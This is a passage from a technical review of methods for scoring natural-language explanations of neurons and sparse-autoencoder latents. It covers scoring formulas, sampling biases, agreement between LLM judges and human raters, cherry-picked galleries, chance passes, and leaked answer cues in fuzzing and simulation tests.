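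Purity can be measured without inactive examples. Bricken and colleagues' figure of 81 per cent for their Arabic-script latent was a purity score. Such a score means little unless we know how often the explanation fits examples in general, because a vague explanation can achieve perfect purity. For example, the explanation "text" fits every activating example of every latent in a language model.

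### Too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts almost all tests of written explanations into one form. Each test needs two lists over the same examples, one with the unit's activity and one with how well each example fits the explanation. The fit may come from a language model, human raters or existing labels. A formula compares the two lists to produce the score, and researchers can choose that formula separately from the rest of the test.

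They illustrate why the choice matters with a neuron that is active on pets. The test set has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. They define three scores:

- Recall is the share of the active examples that fit the explanation.
- Precision is the share of the examples that fit the explanation on which the neuron is active.
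- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of examples that are active and fit, divided by the number that are active or fit.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU scores "pet" above all the other explanations. Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it does not penalize "animal" for being too broad, and precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it does not penalize "dog" and "cat" for being too narrow.

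"Recall" and "precision" don't mean the same thing in every paper. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. Other papers treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as a detector for it, which swaps the two definitions. Recall as Oikarinen and colleagues define it is the feature's purity, and precision is its sensitivity. IoU and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, are the same under either convention and always rank explanations in the same order.

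Many researchers use purity alone, especially for vision models, where they show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether a label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues think this may be the most common way to evaluate an explanation. The label "animal" would pass this test for the pets neuron.

A formula that penalises both errors still doesn't test whether a unit has a single meaning. Suppose a latent is active on all recipes and all football reports, in equal numbers, and nothing else. The explanation "recipes" has a purity of 50 per cent and an F1 score of 0.67. If the explainer writes "recipes or football reports", every score is perfect. That explanation is correct and useful for predicting the latent's activity, but most researchers would not call this latent a single feature.

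### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two general tests of a formula. Both tests start with a unit and a set of labels showing which examples fit the unit's correct explanation.

1. In the missing-labels test, they remove each label with a probability of one half, so that the explanation becomes too narrow.
2. In the extra-labels test, they add labels to random examples until there are about twice as many, so that the explanation becomes too broad.

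A formula passes if, in both tests, the score falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90 per cent of units. This must hold both for real units in vision and language models and for idealised units that match their explanation perfectly.

Of 18 formulas, five passed:

- Pearson correlation, the formula used for simulation
- cosine similarity, which is like correlation but without subtracting the averages
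- the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how precision changes with recall as the threshold varies
- the F1 score
- IoU

Most of the others failed because real units are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on 10 of 10,000 passages. The correct explanation fits exactly those ten, a narrow one fits only five of them, and a broad one fits all ten plus ten others.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
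|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too narrow | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Too broad | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, hardly changes, because almost all the passages are inactive and easy to predict correctly. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions on active passages and the share on inactive ones. It falls for the narrow explanation but barely changes for the broad one, because ten false predictions are a tiny share of 9,990 inactive passages. For units that are active on more than a tenth of the examples, every formula except recall passed the extra-labels test.

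This is a problem for detection, although Oikarinen and colleagues did not test detection under that name. When half the passages activate a latent and half are random inactive ones, the share of correct answers estimates balanced accuracy. A detection score of 95 per cent is therefore good evidence that the explanation is not too narrow, but weak evidence that it is not too broad.

The researchers describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be good. Errors in real explanations may not be random, since an explainer is more likely to write "animal" than "pet or one of these three bears", but the researchers got essentially the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories.

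They also checked the formulas on units whose meaning is known, such as the neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every neuron against its own class and against wrong ones, then measured how consistently the right class scored higher, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets close to 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall reached only 0.67. Cosine similarity is also very sensitive to a unit's average activation, a weakness that these averages do not show.

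### Top-activating plus random examples

Correlation passed both tests when the examples were a random sample. Bills and colleagues instead used half top-activating examples and half random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this mix with 25 of each, correlation failed the extra-labels test. Doubling the labels at random lowered the score for only 60 per cent of the real units, compared with over 99 per cent when the sample was random.

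Top-activating examples are worth including because a random sample may contain no activations for the scorer to predict. If a latent is active on one passage in a thousand, only about 5% of random samples of 50 passages will contain an activating passage. But oversampling top-activating examples leaves few places where the scorer could falsely predict activation.

Testing an explanation only on top-activating and random passages can hide many false predictions. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 of a million passages, and an explanation fits those 1,000 and 9,000 others. The explanation is wrong nine times out of ten when it predicts activity, but each random passage has only a 0.9 per cent chance of being one of the 9,000. In a test with 25 top-activating and 25 random passages, there is about an 80 per cent chance that none of the 9,000 appears. If activity is counted as on or off, the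 explanation then gets a correlation of 1 in the test, compared with 0.31 over all million passages.

In principle, a researcher could correct the bias by giving the random passages more weight, since they represent the rest of the collection, but with only 25 of them the corrected estimate would be almost useless. One false prediction among the 25 would give an estimate of about 40,000 false predictions in total, and none would give an estimate of zero, while the true number is 9,000. A reliable estimate needs thousands of random passages or a deliberate search for inactive passages that fit the explanation.

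This weakness affects the best-known results. Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad, the error their sampling penalises least. Oikarinen and colleagues use this weakness to explain why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even in GPT-4's most confident explanations. Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of sample but correlated ranks instead of values. On the units with known meanings, this combination scored 0.34. Ordinary correlation scored 0.66 on the same kind of sample and 0.88 on a random one.

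The sampling distorts the comparison less when a researcher compares equally broad explanations. It matters most when the researcher uses the score to choose between a general explanation and a specific one, because the sampling does little to lower the general one's score. An explainer tuned for a high score would learn to write general explanations.

### How well language models agree with people

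Researchers can check a scorer's predictions against the unit's real activity without asking people whether they are correct. Human judgments are still needed because interpretability is supposed to help people, and a language model might make good predictions from an explanation that a person would find useless, or might use clues in the passages that a person would miss. Even crude rules that don't use the explanation can score well on some tests.

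Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the whole procedure for 30 latents. For each latent, each person read the same activating passages as the explainer, wrote an explanation, and used it to make predictions for the same 15 new passages as the scorer, GPT-5-mini. The latent's score was the share of these predictions that were correct. On average, 97.3 per cent of a person's 450 predictions matched the model's, but the correlation between a person's scores and the model's averaged only 0.74. For the three people separately, it was 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86.

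Both results can be true because the scores differ so little between latents. At 97.3 per cent agreement, about 12 of the 450 predictions differ, and each can change a latent's score by 1/15, or 0.067. If the 12 fall on different latents, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.046, the expected correlation falls to about 0.74. Most of the 450 predictions were probably easy, like rejecting a passage about politics for a latent about round shapes. Easy predictions raise the agreement but don't show which latents are clearer than others.

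A few different predictions hardly affect the average score of an SAE, but the correlation matters more when a researcher wants to pick out the most interpretable latents. The measured correlation of 0.74 is uncertain because it comes from 30 latents, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87. Scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 for the five SAE designs, somewhat higher than the correlation between GPT-5-mini's scores and people's.

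Raw agreement can overstate a judge's reliability much more when one answer is common. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for latents that control personality traits such as extraversion in a language model's writing. They increased and decreased the activity of 723 candidates and had a language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, judge whether the text changed in the expected way. The judge assessed the changed text rather than a written explanation, but the problem of checking it is the same. Three psychologists also judged all the candidates, discussing their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

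| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the model also selected 75 per cent of the psychologists' 138 features, and call it an effective auxiliary tool. But the psychologists rejected 64 per cent of the 286 candidates the model kept, even though the model had been instructed to reject a candidate when unsure. The model and the psychologists agreed on 505 of the 723 candidates, or 70 per cent. Rejecting every candidate would have matched the psychologists' decisions 81 per cent of the time.

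Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The model kept 40 per cent of the candidates and the psychologists kept 19 per cent. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 56 per cent of candidates, with both keeping about 8 per cent and both rejecting about 49 per cent. They agreed on 70 per cent. Kappa is therefore about (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.31 from the unrounded figures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model like this can shorten the list for people to read, but it loses a quarter of the good features and can't replace human judges. Zhang and colleagues have a psychologist check the model's decisions.

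The same raw agreement can give a quite different kappa in a task where chance agreement is different. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to describe how the text that activates a latent relates to the words the latent makes more likely. Two of the researchers independently sorted 40 latents into three kinds of relation and agreed on 70 per cent of them, the same rate as between Zhang and colleagues' model and psychologists. But with three options, chance agreement was only about 29 per cent, so kappa was 0.58.

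Liu and colleagues' language model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also rated each description from 1 to 5, and a description passed with a rating of at least 4. On the 40 latents, the judge agreed with one researcher on 95 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions and with the other on 92.5 per cent. The two researchers agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent (kappa 0.83). This is stronger evidence than the percentages in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers deliberately chose latents with low, middling and high ratings, so a judge that passed every description would not have matched their decisions well. The researchers did not see the judge's ratings or each other's, but both had co-written the paper, and people with less experience might have agreed less.

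DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the descriptions it judged, and language models may rate their own output more favourably. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6-Sol judge the descriptions for all 250 latents in the main experiment, and it agreed with DeepSeek on 80.4 per cent of the pass decisions. But DeepSeek had passed at least 200 of the 250 descriptions, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed about as often. The rank correlation of 0.65 between the two models' ratings is better evidence that they were responding to the same qualities.

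## How the choice of examples and features misleads

A unit may be active on millions of texts, but an evaluator reads only ten or twenty of them. Similarly, a paper shows a few dozen latents from an SAE that may have millions. The choice of texts or latents can make units look more meaningful than they are, even when every example is genuine.

### One neuron, three meanings

A neuron can seem to have a clear meaning in one dataset and an unrelated one in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940.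 In a collection of novels, the top sentences had characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections (the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences and the novels). BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position as a neuron. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time and looked for a shared property, such as a subject, a phrase or their length. The ten sentences were either those with the highest values for a neuron, those with the highest values for a random direction (a random weighted sum of the 768 numbers), or a random draw. Annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen for their high values or at random. Two annotators judged each set.

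| Sentences shown | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The top sentences do have more in common than random ones. But this is just as true of the top sentences for random directions, so a clear pattern is no evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent anything. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret the result the same way but point out that it was reported without confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rate for neurons could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for random directions.

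On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. This average probably comes from only a few neurons, since the table includes just five to eight neuron judgments for each collection.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. The collections occupy regions of BERT's space so separate that a simple linear classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region need not resemble those furthest along the same direction in another.

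The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore likely to include some close neighbours, which share a theme whether or not the direction has anything to do with it. Top sentences looked more like a group of neighbours when annotators had found a pattern in them. Unusual sentences also recurred across the neurons' top-ten lists. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed these outliers.

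The third cause is that the annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. One reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set of sentences, and another reported 0.56.

Some of BERT's directions did have a consistent meaning, but most patterns found in one collection did not hold in all four. The researchers sorted each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for between 23 and 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs in any single collection, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since five groups in random order would show a steady trend 1.7 per cent of the time in one collection and almost never in all four.

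### Does the illusion affect SAE latents?

The BERT result applies only partly to SAE latents. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so every collection yields a top-ten list, even if it contains nothing the neuron responds to. An SAE latent is zero on most inputs, so a collection with nothing that activates it yields an empty list, which can't mislead. The experiment also used one summary per sentence from the last layer and checked two earlier layers only informally, while SAEs usually work on single tokens. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often descriptions of latents are wrong.

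However, narrow collections can mislead researchers about latents too. A latent that is active on any quantity with a unit would look like a recipe latent in a collection of cookbooks and a dosage latent in a collection of medical notes. A narrow collection might also contain only text on which a latent is weakly active. When the Arabic-script latent described earlier was barely active, only a quarter of the tokens were in Arabic script. In a collection with no Arabic, its top examples would all be weak activations on other text, which might suggest some other meaning. A researcher could notice this by comparing the strength of these activations with the latent's maximum in other collections.

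For both neurons and latents, the remedy is to test an explanation on a different collection of examples from the one that suggested it. As Shi and colleagues note, this can refute a description that fits only one collection, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the direction.

### The top of the activation range

Most displays of a unit show the examples that activate it most strongly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial language model, and illustrated each latent with excerpts from its top 20 inputs. Readers could click through to a larger random sample, but most people remember the excerpts on the page.

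The examples that activate a unit most strongly are the easiest to interpret, partly because they can be nearly all of one kind even when the unit responds to several. Suppose that a unit is active on 1,000 recipes and 1,000 football reports, and that its activation strengths on each kind follow an exponential distribution. The share of examples above a level s is then e^(−s/m), where m is the average strength for that kind. If m is 2 for recipes and 1 for football reports, on average about 18 recipes (1,000 × e⁻⁴) and 0.3 football reports (1,000 × e⁻⁸) exceed a level of 8. The top 20 examples will usually include at most one football report, although football reports make up half of all the examples.

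A latent can also point in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose the network has one direction for recipes and another for football, and a latent picks up 90 per cent of the strength of the first and 30 per cent of the second. A recipe with strength 10 along the first direction then activates the latent at 9, while a football report with strength 10 along the second activates it at 3. High activations therefore come from recipes, but low ones can come from either weak recipes or football reports. Bricken and colleagues suggest such misalignment as one reason their latents were less consistent at low activations.

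*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) divided the activation range of each latent and neuron into 11 equal intervals, from zero to the unit's maximum, and drew examples from all of them. Its researchers had noticed in earlier work that many neurons seem to have one meaning at the top of the range but several further down. One of the researchers, who did not know which units were latents and which were neurons, rated 412 intervals from 162 units. The rubric covered confidence in the explanation, how well the examples fitted it, and whether the unit's effect on the next word made sense. The researchers counted scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that the rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

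This is better evidence than a list of top examples, though it comes from one rater with a stake in the result. Features also become less clear at lower strengths in other tests, including the image tasks at the 99th percentile and the intruder test by decile.

Equal intervals also have a problem, because they contain unequal numbers of examples. Suppose a latent is active on 100,000 tokens with an average strength of 1, again following an exponential distribution. Its maximum will be about 11. The lowest of 11 intervals then contains 63 per cent of the active tokens, and the top five together contain 0.25 per cent. If a display showed the same number of examples from each interval, almost half of them would come from those top five. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, suggests printing the share of activations next to each interval, which would let readers see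 the imbalance.

Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. This justifies weighting examples by strength, but not looking only at the strongest ones. In the last example, the top five intervals contain only 1.7 per cent of the activity, even when tokens are weighted by strength. Weighting does help a lot with some latents. Most of the Arabic-script latent's total activity was on Arabic script, despite its many weak activations on other text.

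Like the intruder test, a list of activating examples does not measure sensitivity, whatever part of the activation range the examples come from. Shi and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with "s" that did not activate on "short" because another latent, specific to that word, activated instead.

### Galleries and random samples

The same problem arises when researchers choose which units to show. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and warns against evaluating methods by their best cases, though it accepts selected examples as illustrations. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that people who inspect visualisations by eye may pick out striking cases without meaning to, and compares the process to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas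 in an inkblot.

A gallery of hand-picked latents gives almost no information about how common interpretable latents are. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, of which 65 per cent were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million. If only one in a thousand of these had a clear meaning, there would still be 12,000 clear latents to choose from, and a gallery of 50 would look just as impressive as if nearly all 12 million were clear. A random sample is much more informative. If 70 of 100 latents in the sample are clear, the true share is probably between 60 and 78 per cent.

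The best-known SAE papers examine both hand-picked and typical latents. Bricken and colleagues studied four hand-picked latents in detail, for Arabic script, DNA, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as text), and assessed typical latents in a separate part of the paper, which includes the blind ratings. Templeton and colleagues also began with four latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and said these were not representative. They had another language model rate how well each description matched the activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and assessed randomly sampled latents separately. Their best-remembered results are still selected ones. Shi and colleagues describe the experiments in which changing a latent changed Claude's output as selected successes, with the strength of each change tuned by hand.

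Even a random sample depends on which units were eligible. Before assessing the typical latent, Bricken and colleagues left out 168 latents that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million, together 11 per cent of the SAE's latents. Leaving them out is reasonable, since nobody can interpret a latent without examples, but the results describe only the other 89 per cent.

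When only a few units meet a stated condition, showing all of them is a good alternative to showing a random sample. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows all eight latents in its sample whose explanations scored over 0.9 but which were never active on new passages written to fit those explanations. Three of the eight may have been inactive because the new passages began immediately with the text that was supposed to activate them. Readers could not have discovered this if the paper had shown only the most dramatic case.

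### High scores by luck

Tests with right answers do not prevent this kind of selection, because meaningless latents can pass by luck. If each latent gets five trials of the intruder test, where a guess is right 20 per cent of the time, the chance of a perfect score is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The chance of at least four correct answers is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.00672

These small chances matter because SAEs have many latents. An SAE with 16,384 meaningless latents would produce about five perfect scores and about 110 scores of at least four out of five, more than enough to fill a gallery of examples.

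More trials help, but how much depends on the pass mark. The table compares several choices. The last column gives the chance that a latent passes if the evaluator's true accuracy on it is 65 per cent, the average for people in Paulo and Belrose's experiment.

| Trials | Correct answers needed | Meaningless latents that pass, out of 16,384 | Chance that a 65% latent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 12% |
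| 5 | 4 | 110 | 43% |
| 20 | 8 | 527 | 99% |
| 20 | 10 | 43 | 95% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.03 | 42% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.4 | 98% |

The third row shows what a standard binomial test would give. A latent passes this test if guessing would do at least as well less than 5 per cent of the time. With 20 trials, eight correct answers are enough. More latents then pass by luck than with five trials and four correct answers, because the test allows a false-pass rate of up to 5 per cent however many trials there are. Extra trials mainly make it easier for latents with modest real accuracy to pass.

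A researcher who tests thousands of latents therefore needs a stricter limit. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent limit by the number of latents, which gives about three in a million here. No latent can meet this limit with five trials, because luck alone gives a perfect score 320 times in a million. With 20 trials, a latent needs at least 14 correct answers, and more than half of the latents with 65 per cent accuracy fail.

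A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of passing latents that passed by luck. If 2,000 latents got at least eight of 20 right and up to 527 of them did so by luck, that share could be as high as about a quarter. The researcher could then raise the pass mark until the share fell to, say, a tenth. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this idea to selecting SAE features.

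Retesting is often the solution that takes the least work. If the 110 lucky latents get five new trials each, fewer than one of them should again score four or more. Their average accuracy will fall from 81 per cent in the first round to 20 per cent in the second. A retest with 20 trials and a pass mark of ten would let through only 0.3 of them on average, while keeping 95 per cent of the second-round latents whose true accuracy is 65 per cent. The retest must use new examples and new intruders, because a language model is likely to repeat its lucky answers if it gets the same questions. A paper should also report the selected latents' accuracy from the second round alone, because selection inflates the first-round scores of good latents too.

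### A change of sample in the Boltz-1 study

Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 latents from Boltz-1, a protein-structure model, with 24 to 54 trials each and a pass mark of 50 per cent accuracy. Even with 24 trials, guessing would reach that mark less than once in a thousand attempts, so luck should account for none of the 17 passes. They also checked the baseline with sets of five examples that all came from different latents. The language model was right in 17 per cent of these trials, which is consistent with guessing.

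Their code also recorded which latents passed a binomial test at the 5 per cent level, and 61 did. At most about seven of these should have passed by chance. But with 42 trials, the median number per latent, 14 correct answers are enough to pass, and few people would call a latent interpretable if the evaluator is wrong two times out of three. The same data could therefore support a headline figure of 12 or 43 per cent, depending on the criterion. The researchers reported 12 per cent, using the stricter criterion, which they had fixed in advance.

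The choice of latents had a larger effect on the answer to the researchers' main question, whether stable latents are more interpretable. A stable latent reappears when someone retrains the SAE from a different random start. The researchers first compared the most and least stable latents, matched for how often they were active, and found no difference in interpretability. But the matching had left them with very active latents, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. A broader sample did show a correlation between stability and interpretability, but partly because it included latents for single amino acids, which tend to be both stable and easy to recognise.

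They then tested latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, because stability had shown the largest benefit there on a separate measure based on existing labels for proteins. In the new sample, nine of the 17 stable latents passed the intruder test (53 per cent), compared with eight of the 124 others (6 per cent).

The difference is too large to be luck, but it isn't representative of the whole SAE. On the label-based measure, which covered 12,204 latents from 21 layers, selecting stable latents multiplied the share of interpretable ones by 1.97 in the chosen band, by 1.47 across all the latents, and by about 1 in the most active fifth. Jedryszek and Crook report the whole sequence and warn that they chose the band knowing where stability helps. If they had reported only the third sample, readers would have seen a very strong result and not how it was reached.

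They also found that a simpler measure, the share of a latent's activity that falls on its most common amino acid, predicted success in the intruder test better than stability did. They thought of this measure after looking at the same 141 latents, so they call the comparison exploratory and ask for a test on new latents.

Selecting latents by stability also changes which kinds a researcher sees. Of the 17 that passed, the stability filter kept six of the seven that respond broadly to one kind of amino acid, but only three of the ten that respond to it in particular contexts. It discarded all three latents for zinc-binding sites and one for a catalytic site, which are more interesting to a biologist. A paper that showed only stable latents would suggest that the SAE had found little except amino acids.

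### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers should start from hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Their example is neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because some might exist by chance or be unimportant to the network's function. A better hypothesis predicts that disabling them will make the network less accurate. The strongest version predicts that accuracy will drop most on images with curves, and that the drop will grow with the neuron's selectivity. It also allows a comparison with the drop caused by disabling a direction spread across many neurons.

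Their earlier experiments show why finding a neuron in a network is weak evidence that the network needs it. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. The networks worked with few such neurons, and some became more accurate. Examples of selective neurons from an ordinary network would have been genuine, but they would still have misled readers about what the network needs.

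Leavitt and Morcos allow that showing something exists can be worthwhile when there are good reasons to doubt it. This is the best defence of the SAE galleries. In 2023 it was unclear whether SAEs could find clean features that were invisible in single neurons, and in 2024 whether they would work on a large commercial model. A few convincing latents were enough to answer both questions, and Bricken and colleagues describe their selected cases as an "existence proof".

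Showing that even one interpretable feature exists requires evidence beyond the examples that suggested it. Neuron 221 would have seemed to represent song titles until someone tested it on text from Wikipedia. The Arabic-script latent passed a much harder test. The researchers identified Arabic script by its characters, compared it with the latent's activity on 40 million tokens, and found a correlation of 0.74. Choosing the best match from a few thousand latents could not produce that correlation by chance.

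Jedryszek and Crook turned the descriptions of all 17 of their passing latents into predictions of this kind. A language model had described one latent as responding to the amino acid proline at structural boundaries in a protein. The latent was active on 86.5 per cent of all prolines, and those prolines were slightly less likely to be at a boundary than prolines in general. The description was therefore right about proline but wrong about boundaries. Of the 16 descriptions that named a testable context, 11 held up. The researchers reran the tests without the proteins that the language model had seen when it wrote the descriptions, and none of the verdicts changed.

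## How test construction and pipeline settings move the score

A written explanation's score should depend on the unit and the explanation, but it also depends on the software that builds the test items and on settings such as the collection of text. The items can give away the right answers, in which case a high score doesn't show that the explanation is good. Changing the settings can also move the scores enough to change how the units rank.

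### Passing a test by counting marks

Fuzzing tests whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. The positives are passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked. The negatives don't activate it, so the software has to select how many tokens to mark and where. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that this selection can reveal which passages are positives.

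Chen studied Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores for the latents of many SAEs. In a positive example, its software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the highest in the passage. In a negative example, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average positive, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30 per cent threshold, which aren't marked in positives, so negatives usually have more marks.

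In the sentence "The chef baked fresh bread", suppose the activations are 0, 2, 6, 0 and 10. Three tokens are active, but only "baked" and "bread" reach 30 per cent of the maximum, so this positive has two marks. If the positives have three active tokens on average, every negative gets three marks. One negative might be "The council approved its budget in March", with "council", "its" and "March" marked. A program can tell the two passages apart by counting marks, without using the explanation or the words. In one real test, all the positives had one mark and all the negatives had two, so counting gave the right answer for all 25 passages.

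Chen's main sample was 500 randomly chosen latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had 1,001 stored runs of the fuzzing test for them, almost all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, typically with 20 positives and five negatives. The language models' balanced accuracy was 0.838, but answering "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from n scored 0.969. This rule gets every negative right and misses only the positives that have exactly n marks, about 6 per cent of them.

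This rule requires n in advance, which the language models did not have. A second rule works without n. It compares the passages in a run and answers "yes" to all those with fewer marks than the most heavily marked one. It scored 0.905 on the same runs. Chen then tested the second rule, unchanged, on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses n scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794, but the rule that works without n had no clear advantage over them. Chen had only 27 runs for that model.

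Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. The reconstruction is convincing because the shuffled order of the passages depends on the number of marks, and Chen reproduced the stored order in every run.

Other software has similar cues. The current version of delphi, an open-source program for fuzzing and detection, always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a negative example. Only 4.3 per cent of positive examples have a mark there, so a rule that checks that position alone scores 0.978. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, avoids this problem because it uses detection, which shows passages without marks.

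### The most that marks can give away

Suppose that a rule uses only the marks and answers "yes" to a share q₊ of the positives and a share q₋ of the negatives. Its balanced accuracy is

½ [q₊ + (1 − q₋)] = ½ (1 + q₊ − q₋)

The difference q₊ − q₋ depends on how differently the software marks the two kinds of passage. The total variation distance (TV) measures this:

TV = ½ Σ |p₊(s) − p₋(s)|

Here p₊(s) and p₋(s) are the shares of positives and negatives with mark pattern s, and the sum runs over all patterns. TV is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no pattern in common. For any rule that uses only the marks, q₊ − q₋ is at most TV, so balanced accuracy is at most ½ (1 + TV).

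For example, if a rule uses only the number of marks, s is that number. Suppose half of the positives have one mark, 30 per cent have two and 20 per cent have three, while every negative has three. TV is then ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8), or 0.8, and the limit is 0.9. The best rule answers "yes" to passages with one or two marks. It classifies 80 per cent of the positives and all the negatives correctly, so its score is exactly 0.9, equal to the limit.

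By the same formula, if positives and negatives have the same distribution of marks, TV is 0 and no rule based on marks can beat guessing. To fix this, Chen rebuilt the tests for the 500 latents, giving each negative the same mark positions as one of the positives. The balanced accuracy of the counting rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499.

### Cues in simulation tests

Simulation requires predicting the activation of every token, and in some passages the position of the strongest activation is predictable. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts them so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token, as it did in 91 per cent of the activating passages. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.732, which would look like an excellent score for an explanation.

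Bills and colleagues' original test sets have a different cue, because they list each neuron's five top-activating passages before the random ones. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every other token. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. GPT-4 could not have used this cue because it did not see the order of the passages. But the comparison shows how much the score depends on recognising the right passages rather than the right tokens.

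Recognising the right passages is a legitimate achievement if the explanation made it possible. A single correlation mixes the two skills, but they can be separated:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Predicting each passage's true average for all of its tokens would give a score of η, which averaged 0.288 for these neurons. Chen recommends reporting r_w as well as the total, because only r_w shows whether an explanation identifies the right tokens.

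Cutting passages at random positions removes the ninth-token cue. In Chen's new 64-token passages, predicting activity on the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003. Joining four of the old passages into a longer one only moved the cue, and predicting activity at the middle of each piece still gave a correlation of 0.496.

### Real and shuffled explanations

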